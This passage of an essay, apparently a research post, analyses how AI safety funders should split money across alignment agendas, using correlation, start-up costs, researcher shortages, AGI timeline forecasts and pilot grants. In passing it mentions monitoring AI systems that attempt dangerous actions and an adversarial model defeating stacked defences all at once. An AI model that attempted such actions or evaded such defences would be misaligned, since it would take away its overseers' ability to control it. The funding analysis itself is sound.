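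People who trained together or defer to the same experts can create the same problem without any AI. *Uncorrelated Bets* gives the example of donors who all rely on the charity evaluator GiveWell, so a mistake in its methods affects all their gifts. In alignment, the equivalent is a small circle of reviewers who decide which proposals look serious. Krakovna credits an early grant programme with bringing in researchers from different backgrounds, and mentions choosing grants by lottery after reviewers remove the weak proposals. A lottery would reduce the influence of the reviewers' shared taste, but it wouldn't help ideas that nobody submits or that reviewers wrongly reject.

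The last source is dependence on the AI companies. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* describes a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. Access to a company's models can play the part of the power supply for research groups that otherwise have little in common. If the company withdraws access, they all stop. Companies may also influence the choice of topics. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written by a fund with an obvious interest in the conclusion, says that the companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as oversight of current large models and tests for dangerous capabilities. A funder can check this for its own grants by asking which of them could continue for a year without a company's cooperation. (Grantees may also depend on the same donors, but that is a matter for coordination among funders.)

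### Rivals and complements

The formula for two bets applies only if one success is enough. Climate grantmakers at the charity Founders Pledge, replying to *Uncorrelated Bets*, said they look for negatively correlated bets. They hedge in the strict sense by supporting both faster decarbonisation and carbon removal, because carbon removal matters more if decarbonisation goes badly.

Alignment grants often relate to each other differently. AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites work on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and on designing systems that don't attempt them. If solving either problem is enough, each effort is a back-up for the other. Two independent efforts with a 30% chance each then give a 51% chance of safety. If both are necessary, the probabilities multiply to 9%. Monitoring might be enough alone for a model not much more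 capable than its monitors. With a far more capable model, it might work only if the model is already mostly well behaved, in which case the funder needs both efforts to succeed.

Correlation has the opposite effect when both parts are necessary. The funder wants them to succeed in the same worlds, and the chance that both succeed rises from 9% to 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1. The rule for dividing money changes too. Suppose the funder has $100 million for two necessary parts, each with the same diminishing returns as in the earlier example (k = $50 million). An even split succeeds 40% of the time, and putting everything into one part never succeeds. The funder has to fund both unless somebody else pays for one of them, but this isn't hedging, because neither part is any use if the other fails.

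The same agenda can be a rival in one plan and a component in another. Dung and Mai present debate and representation engineering as a promising combination because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. But they know of no state-of-the-art model trained with debate, and they leave open whether the two are compatible. Until someone settles that, a funder who backs the combination is paying for three things: debate, representation engineering and a way to make them work together. Even the case for debate, as Arb Research summarizes it, lists three goals, including helping humans supervise strong systems, that are "necessary but probably not sufficient" for safe AGI.

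One critic of Dung and Mai's paper argued that the usual correlations between failures of stacked defences mean little against an intelligent adversary, which can cause several failures together that would normally happen separately. A funder who thinks Adversaria likely should therefore treat a stack of partial defences as closer to a single bet than tests of the separate layers suggest.

Some results help several framings at once, and a funder can value them in the same way. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability, estimates of a model's uncertainty and safer design patterns as ways to strengthen their other defences. Suppose at most one of two agendas can succeed, each has a 30% chance, and a tool would raise each chance by a fifth, to 36%. The tool raises the chance that one of them succeeds from 60% to 72%, the same gain as adding a third agenda that has a 12% chance and succeeds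 only where the other two fail. Such a tool could be an excellent use of a grant even though it solves nothing alone.

It also creates a new link between the two agendas. Arb Research describes one group of researchers who worry that interpretability relies on the assumption that AI will keep running as linear algebra on graphics chips. On very different hardware, these methods for reading and steering models might not work. If a funder's Adversaria and Basinland grants both depend on them, a change in hardware could damage both.

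### Whether different worldviews make different bets

A 2026 essay on how to spend AI safety money argues that most attempts to diversify are too superficial. When money was scarce, the main danger was funding the wrong things. Now that it is becoming abundant, the essayist thinks the greater danger is leaving out whole kinds of work because they don't fit the way funders evaluate proposals. On this view, uncorrelated bets must differ in epistemology (what counts as a good answer), worldview (such as whether the world is something to use or something to be in a relationship with), and way of knowing (since some knowledge comes only from taking part in a practice).

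The essay's examples don't all pass the test of the assumptions table. One example, strengthening democratic institutions so that they can regulate AI, differs from the technical agendas because it could fail through political gridlock while they succeed, or the other way round. But it also partly complements them. Better regulation could make companies pay for Scientist AI, and somebody would still have to make Scientist AI work.

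Another example is training AI systems to care about people, so that the systems do not even consider harming them. This approach reflects a very different worldview from that of an engineer who wants to control a machine, but its technical assumptions are much the same. The designers would still have to train a disposition into a model and hope that it carries over to new situations. Four of the five agendas in the table already rely on the assumption that it will. If that assumption is false, training a model to care and training it to obey will both fail.

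The essay's best empirical example has the same limitation. In a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. According to the essay, a model trained on the resulting constitution was as capable as one trained on a constitution by Anthropic's experts, and showed less bias. This result is a good reason to fund public participation. But both models depended on training that makes a model follow a written constitution, so the result gives no evidence on whether the two approaches would fail separately.

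Uncorrelated bets also don't require different worldviews. Adversaria and Basinland are rival framings, yet both come from the same talk by one computer scientist. They differ on how AI systems respond to training pressure, and people with the same education and standards of evidence can disagree about that.

An unfamiliar worldview may thus reduce the chance of success without reducing the correlation. If an unconventional agenda is independent of the funder's main bet, it can be as valuable as a conventional agenda that has twice its chance of success but a correlation of 0.5 with that bet. If it shares the doubtful assumption, its lower chance of success is not offset in this way. The essay proposes setting criteria for success when a grant is made and reviewing results after 6 to 12 months. That might show whether an unconventional project is going well, but not whether it would fail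 alongside the others.

The essayist has a better case where the table is incomplete. It can't list an assumption that nobody has noticed, and if every applicant and reviewer shares that assumption, every framing could fail at once. Outsiders are more likely to notice it, but they don't need large research grants to do this, and they may not need a different epistemology either. In the discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets*, one commenter looked at the Founders Pledge climate fund and asked what belief all its investments seemed to share. The answer was that the way to deal with climate change is to reach net-zero emissions, which led the commenter to ask about helping people adapt to a warmer world. A Founders Pledge grantmaker agreed that adaptation could be a further hedge if there were promising options, and mentioned resistant grains, but saw reasons to think that work was not particularly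 neglected. An alignment funder could pay a few outsiders to ask the same question about its planned grants before it commits the money.

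## Minimum viable scale when the budget is small

An agenda's minimum viable scale is the smallest sustained spending at which it can produce usable results. A second bet that fails independently of the first is useful only if it has some chance of succeeding, and a research group can be too small to have any chance. Unlike in the example with framings A, B and C, the first dollar spent on a real agenda seldom does the most good. The first few million may go to recruiting a leader, renting computers and negotiating access to models, and if the money stops there, the funder gets no research results.

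### A start-up cost in the example

Suppose the funder has to pay a start-up cost F for each framing before any research begins. A framing that receives x then solves the problem, if it is the right one, with probability

1 − exp(−(x − F)/k)

and has no chance at all if x is less than F. As before, k is $50 million, the budget is $100 million and every number is a stipulation.

If the funder backs both A and B, the best split is still $67 million and $33 million, because the cost F is the same for both. But F leaves less of each grant for research.

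| Start-up cost per framing | Everything on A | $67M on A, $33M on B | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 58.8% | 48.7% |
| $5M | 51.0% | 55.5% | 43.3% |
| $13M | 49.5% | 49.5% | 33.4% |
| $20M | 47.9% | 43.4% | 23.4% |

Hedging is the better plan when the start-up cost F is $5 million and the worse one when F is $20 million, with break-even near $13 million. A hedger pays the start-up cost twice. When F is $20 million, B's $33 million grant leaves less than $13 million for research, yet it takes a third of the budget away from A. Covering all three framings does far worse, because start-up costs then take $60 million of the $100 million.

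Start-up costs also rule out small grants to B. Without start-up costs, B should get money once the total budget passes $35 million, and its share grows smoothly from there. If the start-up cost F is $5 million, B should get nothing until the budget reaches about $72 million, and then about $18 million at once. If F is $20 million, B should get nothing until the budget reaches about $120 million, and then about $43 million. In that case, a $25 million grant to B is a mistake at any budget, even though it would leave $5 million for research after the start-up cost.

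A funder who can't afford to fund a framing properly should therefore drop it. Committees will find this uncomfortable, because a small grant is the natural compromise between members who believe in the framing and members who don't.

### What an agenda needs before it produces anything

An agenda needs more than money to reach its minimum viable scale. Someone has to know which problems are worth attacking, and Resolution argues that researchers acquire this judgment only through long experience and intensive mentoring. Without it, a team of capable beginners may spend a year proving results that don't matter. The group also needs computing power and colleagues who understand the work well enough to say when it is going wrong.

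Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure the value of colleagues using UK universities' scores in a 2008 national research assessment. In their model, a group's strength comes partly from its individual members and partly from every pair of members who can talk to each other. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have 3 pairs and twelve have 66. Average quality should therefore rise with size until the group is too large for people to keep up with everyone and splits into smaller circles.

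The 45 applied mathematics groups in the data fit this pattern well. Quality rose with size up to about 12 or 13 researchers and much more slowly after that. Kenna and Berche define the critical mass as half of this breakpoint, the size at which a small group starts to gain more from an extra researcher than a large group does. They put it at two or fewer for pure mathematics, about 6 for applied mathematics, 13 for physics and 20 for medical sciences. For computer science they found three candidates that fit about equally well, at roughly 6, 16 and 25, and concluded that the field is made up of several subjects with different ways of working.

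These figures are useful as a rough ordering, but they don't show that smaller groups produce nothing. The critical mass is the group size at which adding a researcher does the most good, which is a weaker claim than the example's assumption of a start-up cost. Good groups also attract more people, so the correlation may partly reflect quality leading to growth. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation because it wouldn't produce a breakpoint. A follow-up paper, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence of a critical mass, and that some small groups do as well as large ones or better.

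Continuity is harder to measure. When the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced its 2025 funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it said the money would let it offer long-term positions and build programmes whose effects compound over years. Any grantee has reason to say this, but a researcher with a one-year contract will spend part of the year looking for the next one, and is unlikely to start a project that needs three years. A funder who wants to know whether an agenda is above its threshold should therefore look at how much of the agenda's funding is assured each year, and for how many years. A single grant of $3 million may support a team of six for two years, with nothing left afterwards.

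### Theory and large experiments

Theoretical research can be viable on a very small budget. In its first round, the Corrigibility Research Fund gave $20,000 to a philosophy graduate and an economist to spend eight weeks on a mathematical definition of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They plan to check their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The project may well fail, but it's not obvious that another million dollars would improve its chances.

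Experiments on the largest models have a higher minimum budget because they need engineers, a great deal of computing, and access to the models. Resolution expects developers to hold back some of their most capable models for long periods, and to share them with outsiders only after the outsiders have invested heavily in security. That investment is a start-up cost, about the same whether a group then runs one experiment or a hundred. Some experiments don't need the largest models, though. The corrigibility fund also paid $35,000 for a project that will test models for corrigibility and try to train it into open-weight models. The minimum budget for an empirical agenda therefore depends on whether researchers can answer its question with a small model.

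A low start-up cost makes theory an attractive hedge. If a funder with $100 million backs A, an experimental framing that costs $20 million to start, adding a second framing, B, is worthwhile as long as B costs less than about $10 million to start. A theoretical framing could easily cost less than that.

Resolution doesn't fit this division neatly, because it leans toward theory but plans to be large. It aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years and set out to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Some of this money is for AI systems that do part of the research, which takes a lot of computing even though Resolution plans no large training runs. Its other argument for size is that people in the same building can exchange ideas every day, whereas separate organisations that share ideas every six months will get only a handful of exchanges if superintelligence arrives in a few years.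 Resolution adds that no existing theory nonprofit has changed how developers train their largest models.

The people making this case for scale were asking for money, and their case doesn't establish that theory fails below $100 million. Their plan also suggests that the useful unit is smaller. They want to keep the focus and low overhead of small teams by giving a handful of research directors wide control over their areas. If five directors shared 40 to 80 staff, each would have 8 to 16 people, which is close to the breakpoint that Kenna and Berche found for applied mathematics. The parts that need size are security, computing and fundraising.

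Several agendas can share staff. In FAR.AI's early days, one of its board members saw a few agendas running at scale, mainly RLHF and interpretability, while individuals and teams of two or three pursued many very different ideas. The board member thought many of these ideas deserved more support, but the big organisations had good reasons to concentrate on their own. FAR.AI responded by employing engineers, junior scientists and communications staff who could support outside research leads, and then investing more in whatever worked. By 2025 it had over $30 million in commitments and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, though the money also pays for events, fellowships and a policy team.

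If A and B share one start-up cost of $20 million, hedging again beats concentration, by 51.9% to 47.9%. But groups that rely on the same engineers, security and model access can also lose them at the same time. A funder with $100 million may be able to afford a second framing only if it shares these resources with the first.

University researchers get a similar subsidy, since an established professor may already have a salary, students and colleagues. UK AISI chose the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project from more than 800 applications, with £27 million available. That is an average of at most £450,000 per grantee, which would be a small budget for a new institute.

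### When a small grant is worth making

The Corrigibility Research Fund seems to clearly violate the rule against funding below the threshold. Its manager, Max Harms, received over 100 applications, with requests totaling around $2.5 million. He gave $132,000 to eight recipients, as he reports in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*. The largest grant was $35,000. The smallest was $1,500, for a palliative care physician who wants to study cases where an AI overrides a person's decision for that person's benefit. Harms says there is a good chance that many of the grantees won't deliver anything important.

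However, he writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that if $25,000 moves someone from building more capable AI into alignment, the career change matters vastly more than the project. He also admits that most people don't change careers easily, and that those who do are prone to leave again. He looked for relative outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before there was any money in it. Several of his other grants help existing researchers continue their work. One recipient is an independent researcher who depends on grants like this, and another is a new research group that got $20,000 partly to encourage bigger funders to give more.

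It can be worth paying to keep an agenda's experts together even when the agenda itself is unaffordable. Suppose again that F is $20 million, so that a funder with $100 million should put everything into A, but that another $100 million may arrive later. With $200 million, the funder would want to fund B as well. Suppose also that $3 million now would keep B's few experts together and cut B's later start-up cost to $5 million. Spending the $3 million lowers the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points if the new money never comes and raises it by about 1.9 points if it does. The grant is worth making if the funder thinks the new money is more than about 28% likely.

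A small grant can also be worthwhile for what the funder learns from it. In the example, whether B should get $33 million or nothing depends on whether F is $5 million or $20 million, so a pilot that settled the value of F would be useful even if it produced no findings about alignment. Before paying, the funder should be able to name a result that would change the next decision. Many small grants fail this test. A pilot provides no information if B's supporters would blame a failure on the pilot's size and everyone else would dismiss a success as a fluke.

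These exceptions hold only if someone can pay for the next step. A career change that leads to no job is a waste, and so is an encouraging pilot that no one can afford to follow up.

### Whether the budget is still small

Advice about small budgets no longer fits Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

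Much of this funding goes out in large grants. Besides the grant to Resolution, Coefficient Giving reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab known for work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers new organisations from $200,000 to over $200 million.

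Other funders have grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for thirteen funders that total about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in recorded giving in 2025. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, but funding is clearly growing.

Far more money may follow. Anthropic's stock market debut valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, might together have $400 billion to give, but warns that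 this depends on the value of two volatile companies. Most of that money will go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much money would reach the field. It starts from the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then estimates how much of it they can sell, how fast they will give and what share will go to AI safety in a strict sense. In the base case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. About $20 billion accumulates unspent by the end of 2032, and capacity doesn't catch up until 2033.

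PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and some of its inputs already look low. It values the founders' pool at $78 billion, well below the later pledge. Its estimate of what the field can use in 2028 is less than what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. These two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the definitions differ and a three-year commitment counts in full when signed. But the field may be able to absorb money faster than estimated. The gap between money and capacity is the more believable part of the result, because a large gap would remain even if both were off by a factor of two.

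The earlier conclusion reverses for a funder with $400 million. If each framing has a start-up cost of $20 million, the best plan funds all three and succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with 60% for funding A alone. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a funder of this size to leave out a plausible framing.

A framing can still be underfunded when the field as a whole is well funded. Coefficient's billion also has to cover security, training programmes and organisations like Epoch that aren't trying to solve alignment. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms claims that nearly all safety funding goes to evaluations, interpretability or control, meaning safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned. If he is roughly right, corrigibility researchers have a small budget however large the total is. His fund promised at least $200,000 for 2026, about 0.02% of what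 Coefficient plans to commit.

### When people are the scarce resource

Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The thirteen funders in the Manifund bulletin have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff on AI safety, so each full-time equivalent would have to move around $13 million in 2026. When Coefficient advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, it expected a new hire to move over $30 million in the first year and warned that each unfilled post would probably leave millions unspent for another year.

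A critic of that advertisement doubted this. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on part-time evaluators. According to Manifund, twelve of them recommended $63 million across 115 grants in 2026. The reply was that answering applications is easier than the work Coefficient was hiring for. It wanted people who could identify organisations the field lacked and find people to found them, which takes far more time per dollar. By mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, so it had either filled them or couldn't take on more people for the time being.

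Both sides have a point, but the shortage they describe affects some rival framings more than others. Another grant to an organisation the funder already knows takes little time. Funding an unfamiliar framing requires a grantmaker who can tell good work in it from bad, and finding or training that person takes time before any grant can be made. Harms thinks his advantage is that he is both an expert on corrigibility and willing to make very small grants, since most donors don't understand the subject and most experts have no money to give.

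Small grants take more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than large ones. The average award in Harms's first round was $16,500, and a funder who gave away $1 billion at that rate would have to make about 60,000 grants. Harms used an AI model to check his judgments on 93 applications, which took about 13 hours, and he changed his mind in a fair number of cases. But he notes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that always answering "Not Promising" would have matched his judgments more often than the model did. Large funders will probably leave small grants to others. Coefficient handed its programme for career changers to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in September 2026, and BlueDot has now made more than 1,200 grants totalling about $9 million.

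The shortage of researchers is mainly at the senior level. UK AISI turned away most of its 800 applicants, and Harms thought about a quarter of his were promising or very promising, so plenty of people want to do the work. Resolution says the field lacks experienced researchers who could help found new organisations, and admits that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Its founders came from UK AISI and Timaeus, so at first Coefficient's largest AI safety grant moved senior researchers between organisations without adding any.

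Suppose the funder has $400 million but only 20 people can lead alignment research, and each can make good use of $5 million. Together they can use $100 million, and the other $300 million achieves nothing. The funder is now dividing people instead of money, so k is 10 leaders, and the start-up cost is replaced by the number of leaders a framing needs before it can produce anything. If that number is two, placing 13 leaders in A and 7 in B succeeds 51.8% of the time, against 50.1% for putting all 20 in A. If it is three, the same split succeeds 47.8% of the time, against 49.0% for putting all 20 in A. A funder with $400 million can therefore face the same choice as one with $100 million.

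This assumes that resources can move freely between framings, which is true of money but not of researchers. Suppose a framing needs three leaders to get started, and seven of the 20 researchers are specialists in B who would be no use in A. Backing both framings then has a 47.8% chance of success, compared with 37.9% for backing only A and leaving the seven idle. If the seven could do some work in A, moving them there would be better only if they were at least 85% as productive as A's own people. A specialist in proofs about worst-case behaviour seems unlikely to reach that level soon in a laboratory that studies training runs. So a shortage of people often favours hedging, even where a shortage of money would not.

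Money can ease the shortage of researchers a little. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries, which may draw researchers out of AI companies, and Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. If AI systems become good enough to do research with little supervision, computing will replace some of the missing people, and minimum scale can again be measured in dollars. Resolution is betting on this but isn't confident that it will happen in time. It also doesn't plan to hire early-career people who need substantial mentoring, and worries that this will leave them with fewer opportunities. Somebody else has to train them. A $25,000 grant to a beginner looks trivial in a billion-dollar budget, but it is one of the few purchases that might increase the number of senior researchers later.

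## Research lead times, deadlines and the value of learning

Training a senior researcher takes years, and so does much of the research. An agenda's lead time is the number of years between funding it and having results that developers can use. If powerful AI arrives before then, the work is too late to help, even if its framing was right. The example with framings A, B and C covered whether the money would solve the problem, but not when.

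### Weighting a framing by its chance of arriving in time

Suppose a funder is comparing two agendas from rival framings. One takes three years, and its framing has a 40% chance of being right. The other takes eight years, and its framing has a 60% chance. The funder thinks the three-year agenda has a 70% chance of producing results before the deadline, and the eight-year agenda a 40% chance. As before, all the numbers are stipulations. The chance that a framing is right and its results also arrive in time is

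0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the three-year agenda

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the eight-year agenda

so the less likely framing is the better single bet.

The deadline here is the last moment developers could use the results. It could come before anyone builds AGI, because a company needs time to work a new method into its training, or after, if people can still correct the first very capable systems.

The funder can derive both the 70% and the 40% from one estimate, the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If that chance is 11%, the probability that the deadline is still ahead is 0.89³, or 70%, after three years and 0.89⁸, or 39%, after eight. The eight-year agenda is the better bet if the yearly chance is below about 8%, which puts the median deadline more than eight years away.

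When the funder splits the money, these weights replace the probabilities p_i in the earlier formula. With $100 million, k = $50 million and no deadline, the best split is $60 million for the eight-year agenda and $40 million for the three-year one. With the deadline, it is $46 million for the eight-year agenda and $54 million for the three-year one. The deadline gives the three-year agenda the larger share but moves only about $14 million, so the eight-year agenda still gets almost half the budget.

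Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the deadline is independent of which framing is right, and it may not be. For example, an adversarial world might be more likely if capabilities advance suddenly, and a sudden advance would also bring the deadline forward. A slow agenda suited to that world would then be late in the cases where people needed it. If the eight-year agenda's framing has only a 50% chance of being right in the worlds where its results arrive in time, the agenda's weight falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

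### How far away the deadline is

Forecasters disagree enough about AI timelines to reverse the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

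The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects its milestones much sooner. In its August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance that one will exist by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. His forecast assumes that development goes as fast as the technology allows. The two dates are three and eight years after January 2027, so they fit the example directly.

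| Forecast treated as the deadline | Three-year agenda | Eight-year agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead's, for an automated coder | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| The median expert's, for AGI | at most 0.40 | at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

The second row follows from the expert figures, which imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and so a smaller chance by 2035. A funder who weights the two rows equally gets at most 0.28 for the three-year agenda and at least 0.30 for the eight-year one. The two agendas are nearly tied, which is a good reason to fund both.

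Part of the disagreement is about which milestone to count. An automated coder would probably come well before AGI in the institute's demanding sense, and it may not be the deadline for anything. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

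The early forecasts are also unstable. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update barely changed them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They reach this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They were reacting to an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. If they are right, and if that milestone is the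 deadline, both agendas in the example will probably be late.

Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The institute's survey contains an example. When it opened, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person about an hour and a half, and the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already credited an Anthropic model with three hours and six minutes. Still, a forecaster who accurately predicts the next 18 months of test results could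 be wrong about when, or whether, those results lead to something that ends the chance to do alignment research.

### A portfolio across deadlines

Cotton-Barratt (2017), a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a talk for spreading effort over several possible dates for AI's arrival, and sketched four scenarios. If AI is less than 10 years away, nobody has time to complete a degree and then a doctorate, but it is easier to guess who the important actors will be. With 10 to 25 years, people can build careers, institutions and academic fields. With 25 to 60 years, research paradigms may change several times, so good foundations matter more than speed. Beyond 60 years, the problems are too hard to foresee, and he would invest in broad institutions that help later generations think clearly.

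He rejected doing only what seems useful in every scenario, because people may notice the best opportunities only when they picture a particular one. He also rejected concentrating on the likeliest scenario, because people may have much more leverage over another (roughly, how much a year of work changes the outcome if that scenario turns out to be real). Multiplying likelihood by leverage is better, but leverage falls as more people take the same opportunities. The remaining option is a portfolio whose shares depend on probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns.

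The argument also implies, though he didn't spell it out, that only people working now can help if AI arrives early. Someone who starts in 2035 can help if AI arrives in 2050, but not if it arrives in 2030. Suppose other funders will put $100 million into the right framing over the next decade, with k = $50 million. Under the example's formula, if the deadline is late, a dollar spent today adds only exp(−2), or about a seventh, of what it would add without that later money. A funder should therefore aim the next dollar at the early deadline unless the late one is more than about seven times as likely.

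Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to resist this. He applies comparative advantage over time, and thinks later researchers will see the concrete problems more clearly, while people today are better placed to build things that compound, such as research communities. A dollar spent training someone in 2026 may be worth several spent in 2040. The calculation treats early and late dollars as interchangeable, so it applies to ordinary research projects but not to training or building institutions.

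He adds that most projects should focus on one main scenario but avoid damaging the others. For example, telling everyone that AI will certainly arrive in five years might look sensible to someone who believes it, but if it takes 25, people will remember the false alarm and stop listening. He gave the talk almost ten years ago, so the period covered by his shortest scenario is nearly over. A student who began that "too late" path of a degree and a doctorate in 2017 would be finishing it about now.

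### Learning before committing the money

So far the funder decides once. Most funders can instead make a small grant, see what happens, and then decide about the rest.

If two framings each have a 50% chance of being right and $100 million is split equally between them in advance, with k = $50 million again, the chance of success is 63.2%. The funder could instead spend $10 million on each framing, receive a signal about which one is right, and then divide the remaining $80 million.

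| How often the signal is correct | Best division of the last $80M (favoured / other) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | $40M / $40M | 63.2% |
| 60% | $50M / $30M | 64.0% |
| 75% | $67M / $13M | 68.1% |
| 90% | $80M / $0 | 76.9% |
| 100% | $80M / $0 | 83.5% |

A weak signal is worth almost nothing, and most of the benefit comes as the signal approaches certainty. A funder whose signal is correct only 60% of the time could lose about $2 million of the $100 million and still do as well as the fixed split, but a committee could easily spend that much on reviewing the pilots. The figure rises to about $14 million with the 75% signal and $40 million with a perfect one.

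Overreacting to a signal can also lower the chance of success, which falls from 68.1% to 67.1% if the funder gives all $80 million to the framing that a 75% signal favours.

The gain comes from holding the $80 million back. Economists call an opportunity to invest later, without an obligation to do so, a real option, by analogy with the financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Option value is the value of being able to change course after learning more. It can justify a pilot for a framing that doesn't yet deserve a research budget. In the earlier example with $100 million, framing C had a 10% chance of being right and received nothing. A $5 million pilot that settled whether C is right would raise the chance of success from 58.8% to 65.8%. If C is wrong, as is likely, the funder has lost $5 million, and otherwise the funder can move all the remaining money to C. No real pilot is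 that decisive, but the example shows why a funder should decide separately whether to back an unlikely framing and whether to test it.

### Parallel research and development

The US Air Force faced this choice when it developed new aircraft. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the Air Force should run competing projects side by side when it wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's description of the paper adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

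*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor design if it doesn't.

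| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90M | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88M | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91M | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80M | 66 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. A third costs more but saves time, and Nelson found it worthwhile if each month of delay costs $1 million. Scherer added the last row, objecting that Nelson had overlooked testing designs in series, which costs least and takes longest. Scherer finds that a sponsor should run more projects in parallel when the payoff from success is large. Working in series makes more sense if each finished project helps the next, while exchanges between teams working at the same time favour parallel work.

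In Nelson's example, an aircraft is still useful if it arrives late, but an alignment result that arrives after the deadline may be worthless. This strengthens the case for working in parallel. If the fighter had no use after 50 months, developing three prototypes at once would succeed 78% of the time. Testing them one after another would succeed only 40% of the time, because only the first prototype could lead to a finished aircraft by then.

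The wartime atomic bomb programme had a deadline and a great deal of money. The US authorities began with five ways to produce fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The planners' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 it had proved so difficult that the planners cancelled its plant. A funder who had backed only the favourites of 1941 would have learned this with little time left to develop another method.

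But the bomb's engineers could weigh what a method produced, and it is fairly clear whether a prototype fighter can fly. Pilot projects in alignment seldom produce such clear results.

### When learning comes too late or says too little

Suppose spending the whole $100 million at once would produce results before the deadline, but staging the money delays the second part. If the deadline arrives before the second part produces results, only the first $10 million in the right framing counts, and the chance of success is 18%. With the 75% signal, staging beats the fixed split only if the second part has at least a 90% chance of producing results in time. With a perfect signal, a 69% chance is enough. If the deadline has an 11% chance of arriving each year, the 75% signal doesn't justify even a one-year delay, but a perfect signal justifies a three-year delay.

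Funders with short timelines therefore have less use for pilots than funders with long ones. They could still fund pilots and the main research at the same time and redirect money as results come in, which would give up some of the option value but keep the main research going.

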